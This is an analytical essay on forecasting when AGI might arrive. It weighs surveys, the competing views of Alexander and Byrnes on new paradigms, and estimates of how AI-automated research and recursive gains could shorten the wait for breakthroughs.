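In the best-known survey on this question, by contrast, 76% of those who answered thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. This wording of the question follows Landymore's description in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey of 475 people in March 2025, along with a report by 24 researchers.

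About 67% of the respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to Teun van der Weij's summary of the survey on the forum LessWrong. The Decoder reports that 53% were from North America. The question covered all current approaches, not only language models.

Most of the people surveyed were outside the companies that train the largest models, so they may have known less about recent results, but they also had less financial stake in the answer. They also distrusted the measurements that trend arguments depend on. In AAAI (2025), 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research.

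It is hard to know what respondents meant by scaling. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as reasoning models appeared. A respondent thinking only of larger text-trained models could have answered "unlikely" and still expected reasoning training to bring a lot of progress. The question also didn't cover how many breakthroughs were missing or when they might come.

A forecaster who wants to use the survey has to turn its words into numbers. If the 76% meant a 15% chance that scaling is enough and everyone else meant 60%, to use invented figures, the average is about 26%. Using 26% instead of Hassabis's 50% as the probability that no breakthroughs remain lowers the chance of AGI within five years from 62% to 44%, if the other assumptions stay the same.

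People who reject scaling don't necessarily expect a long wait for human-level AI. Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun had told AFP that simply enlarging language models would not produce it. In another interview that year, according to 80,000 Hours, he said the wait might not be decades but "several years". He evidently expects somebody to find the missing idea soon.

### Where a new paradigm would start

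If Scott Alexander is right, the number of remaining breakthroughs matters much less. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that past paradigms were useful because they let scaling continue after the old method stopped turning extra computing power into better results. While language models still improve with scale, laboratories have little reason to risk money on a replacement. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have. Progress would then resume where it left off, at about the same rate.

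If he is right, a forecaster can extend today's trend to human level without believing that language models will reach it. The shift from larger training runs to reasoning models in 2024 fits his account well.

But Alexander's argument depends on the replacement being available when it is needed. His own use of Lindy's law gives a 4/13, or 31%, chance of another advance as big as the transformer within four years. If language models stalled in 2030, the odds would be about two to one that no such advance had arrived. He would answer that it might already exist as a proposal that no laboratory has tried at full size. Deep learning was once such a proposal, but the field had to wait decades for the computing power it needed.

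His argument also assumes that the trend measures the right thing. A model that remembers nothing after each job can still set records on tasks of a few hours. If continual learning needs a new paradigm, the benchmarks might not show a stall, and laboratories might start looking for that paradigm late.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, expects a much more abrupt change. He doubts that language models will ever reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. He thinks a different method, closer to the brain's way of learning, will reach it after looking unimpressive for most of its development. Once that method does something striking that language models can't, he expects researchers to need zero to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. A team of 100 people could do 30 person-years of work in under four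 months.

Byrnes thinks language models reached roughly human level early because they imitate what people have written. A system that learned in a more brain-like way would have to work things out for itself, so it would be worse than existing chatbots until it was nearly finished. He compares it to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of training to match a skilled Go player but little more to beat everyone.

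Other safety researchers object that a weaker version of any new method would come first. Developers could combine it with language models, so its effects would show up gradually in existing trends. Early versions would also be inefficient and need huge data centres. Chess and Go programs took years to pass through the range of human skill, and by one rough estimate a program needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled to far beyond the best human.

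The two sides also disagree about what evolution shows. One side argues that evolution built the human brain through small changes, most of which must have been useful on their own, so a partial copy of the brain should be useful too. The other side replies that inventors improved the steam engine gradually, yet engineers who copied a modern one part at a time might have nothing that ran until they added the last part.

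Past advances in AI give the objectors some support, since the transformer was already several times more efficient than the older LSTM network in small training runs. But those advances all come from the family of methods that Byrnes thinks will fall short, so they may be weak evidence about the advance he has in mind.

Alexander and Byrnes could agree that one breakthrough remains and give it the same chance of arriving by 2030. But Alexander would expect warning from the trends, whereas Byrnes thinks today's benchmarks are almost useless for predicting the date and that scaling up the breakthrough could take a few months.

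### When AI speeds up the search

Kokotajlo thinks current models' limitations in continual learning and in learning from small amounts of data might be real obstacles to AGI, but he doubts that AI needs to overcome either one to automate AI research. Developers could pool the experience of all their deployed agents, give them huge files to consult, and update the models often. Research would then speed up, and he expects the missing breakthroughs to follow soon after. On this view, automating AI research could require no further breakthroughs even if AGI required two.

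Faster research raises the arrival rate used to convert a count of breakthroughs into a date. If the rate doubles from one breakthrough every five years to one every two and a half, every percentile of the wait halves, so the median wait for two breakthroughs falls from 8.4 years to 4.2.

| Pace of research | Median wait for two breakthroughs | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.4 years | 26% |
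| Doubles now | 4.2 years | 59% |
| Doubles in three years' time | 5.7 years | 41% |
| Rises 20% every year | 5.1 years | 49% |
| Half the work goes ten times faster | 4.6 years | 54% |

A doubling that starts in three years helps much less with an early date, because most of the five-year period has passed by then.

The last row of the table shows why large gains in one part of research lead to modest gains overall. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that ten times faster, 100 hours of work would take 50 + 5 = 55 hours, so the overall pace would rise by a factor of 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the pace would only double. If coding were a quarter of the work, a tenfold gain would raise the pace by a factor of 1.3, and the median wait would be 6.5 years.

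The scale-up lag might not shrink either. If it stays at two years because data centres take as long to build as before, doubling the pace of discovery lowers the median from 10.4 years to 6.2.

A one-off speed-up also wears off if ideas keep getting harder to find. In the earlier invented example, each breakthrough takes twice as much research as the one before, annual research doubles every five years, and breakthroughs arrive at five, ten and fifteen years. If AI doubles annual research from today and everything else continues as before, the breakthroughs arrive at about 2.9, 6.6 and 10.8 years. The gaps between them grow from 2.9 years to 3.7 and 4.2, and eventually approach five.

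To keep the gaps between breakthroughs short, AI has to keep getting better at research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a system's contribution a "recursive gain" if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work. Progress can speed up for a while without recursive gains, because more contributors work in parallel and share their results. Such a temporary speed-up can be enough for a forecast that assumes only one or two more breakthroughs.

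### How much faster research has become

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by its own models. It also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

The two findings are compatible. If Claude's 26% took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the pace would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The real effect could be smaller, because people still have to check the work, or because some of it is experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. It could be larger if researchers now concentrate on the parts that matter most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating a growing AI share of research as proof of sustained self-improvement.

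*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of how much AI helps individual workers, and they vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated roughly four times. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The first two figures are people's own impressions, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a good engineer often improves a program by deleting some. All of the figures have been rising, though.

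Cunningham and colleagues then asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Their answer depends on three quantities.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency relative to that of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that developers get from a given amount of computing power. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at one.

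A tenfold gain in efficiency raises capability by about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

The last quantity is the effect of capability on research, which nobody has measured well. For the process to sustain itself, those 15 points have to make research ten times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point, so that the next tenfold gain comes just as quickly. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, which over 15 points makes research less than four times as productive.

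By this estimate, AI progress isn't accelerating under its own power, but feedback still adds to it. At 9%, each improvement leads to a further one about 0.6 times as large, then another 0.6 times as large as that, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 times the original improvement. The researchers also think this percentage has been increasing.

The threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year once every kind of improvement is included. Using that estimate and changing nothing else gives a return to research of 2.1 and a threshold of about 7%, which is below their estimate of the actual effect. The threshold could also be higher than 15% if total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, because the return to research would then be lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing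 power devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

An early date also does not require self-sustaining acceleration. If AI made research four times as fast and then stopped speeding it up, the median wait for two breakthroughs would be 2.1 years.

### Engineering and discovery

All of this assumes that breakthroughs come sooner in proportion to how much research speeds up, but AI may speed up some kinds of research far more than others.

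Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking a result takes little computing power, as when an agent tries to make a model run faster on the same chips. They expect smaller gains in designing new architectures, where checking takes much more. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run, so an automated researcher that judged ideas by small experiments would have underrated it. Larger experiments need more chips, which are already scarce. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

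Gains from optimisation also run out. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it eliminates that process's cost, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary bursts of progress "growth spurts". They also point out that AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms while its other abilities lag for lack of data. AI research would then speed up without bringing AGI much closer.

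The AI Futures Project similarly distinguishes coding from research taste, the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from them. In its model, once AI has automated coding, further coding improvements matter less and less because researchers are waiting for computing power. Progress then depends mostly on taste. Under the group's median assumptions, if only taste kept improving after AI had taken over all the research, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of its simulations, each doubling would instead be quicker than the last.

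OpenAI's claims so far are about carrying out research tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security (2026), the agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

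The test by Kirgis and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Agents did all the engineering on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with a different company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and got a similar result. The agents had an easier job than a researcher looking for a breakthrough, because someone else had already chosen the question.

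Other evidence on research ideas conflicts. Si and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that people rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in AI's research taste and execution. A good rating shows that an idea looks promising to other researchers, but many of the best ideas in AI's history did not look promising at first.

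In Hassabis's Einstein test, a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 must try to derive general relativity. This comes closer to testing discovery itself, and it fits his demand that AI should pose important conjectures as well as prove them. By 1911, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. He still had to see that the two were connected. A machine given that problem might find the connection after a thousand years of thinking, but somebody would first have to choose the problem.

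A version of the test based on AI's own history would be more useful for estimating how soon AI breakthroughs will come. Developers could train a system only on text from before 2017 and ask it for a better language network than the LSTM. It would have far more training text than a system limited to text up to 1911. Attention, the transformer's main ingredient, had been in published papers since 2014. Anyone could check the system's proposals by training small models, because the transformer's advantage appears even at that size. Developers would have to keep later ideas out of both the text and the practice problems, which would be difficult.

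If an AI system proposed an idea like the transformer and picked it out from its other ideas, a forecaster would have good reason to multiply the expected rate of breakthroughs. Figures on coding justify a smaller increase, because they show only that AI can shorten the work between one idea and the next.
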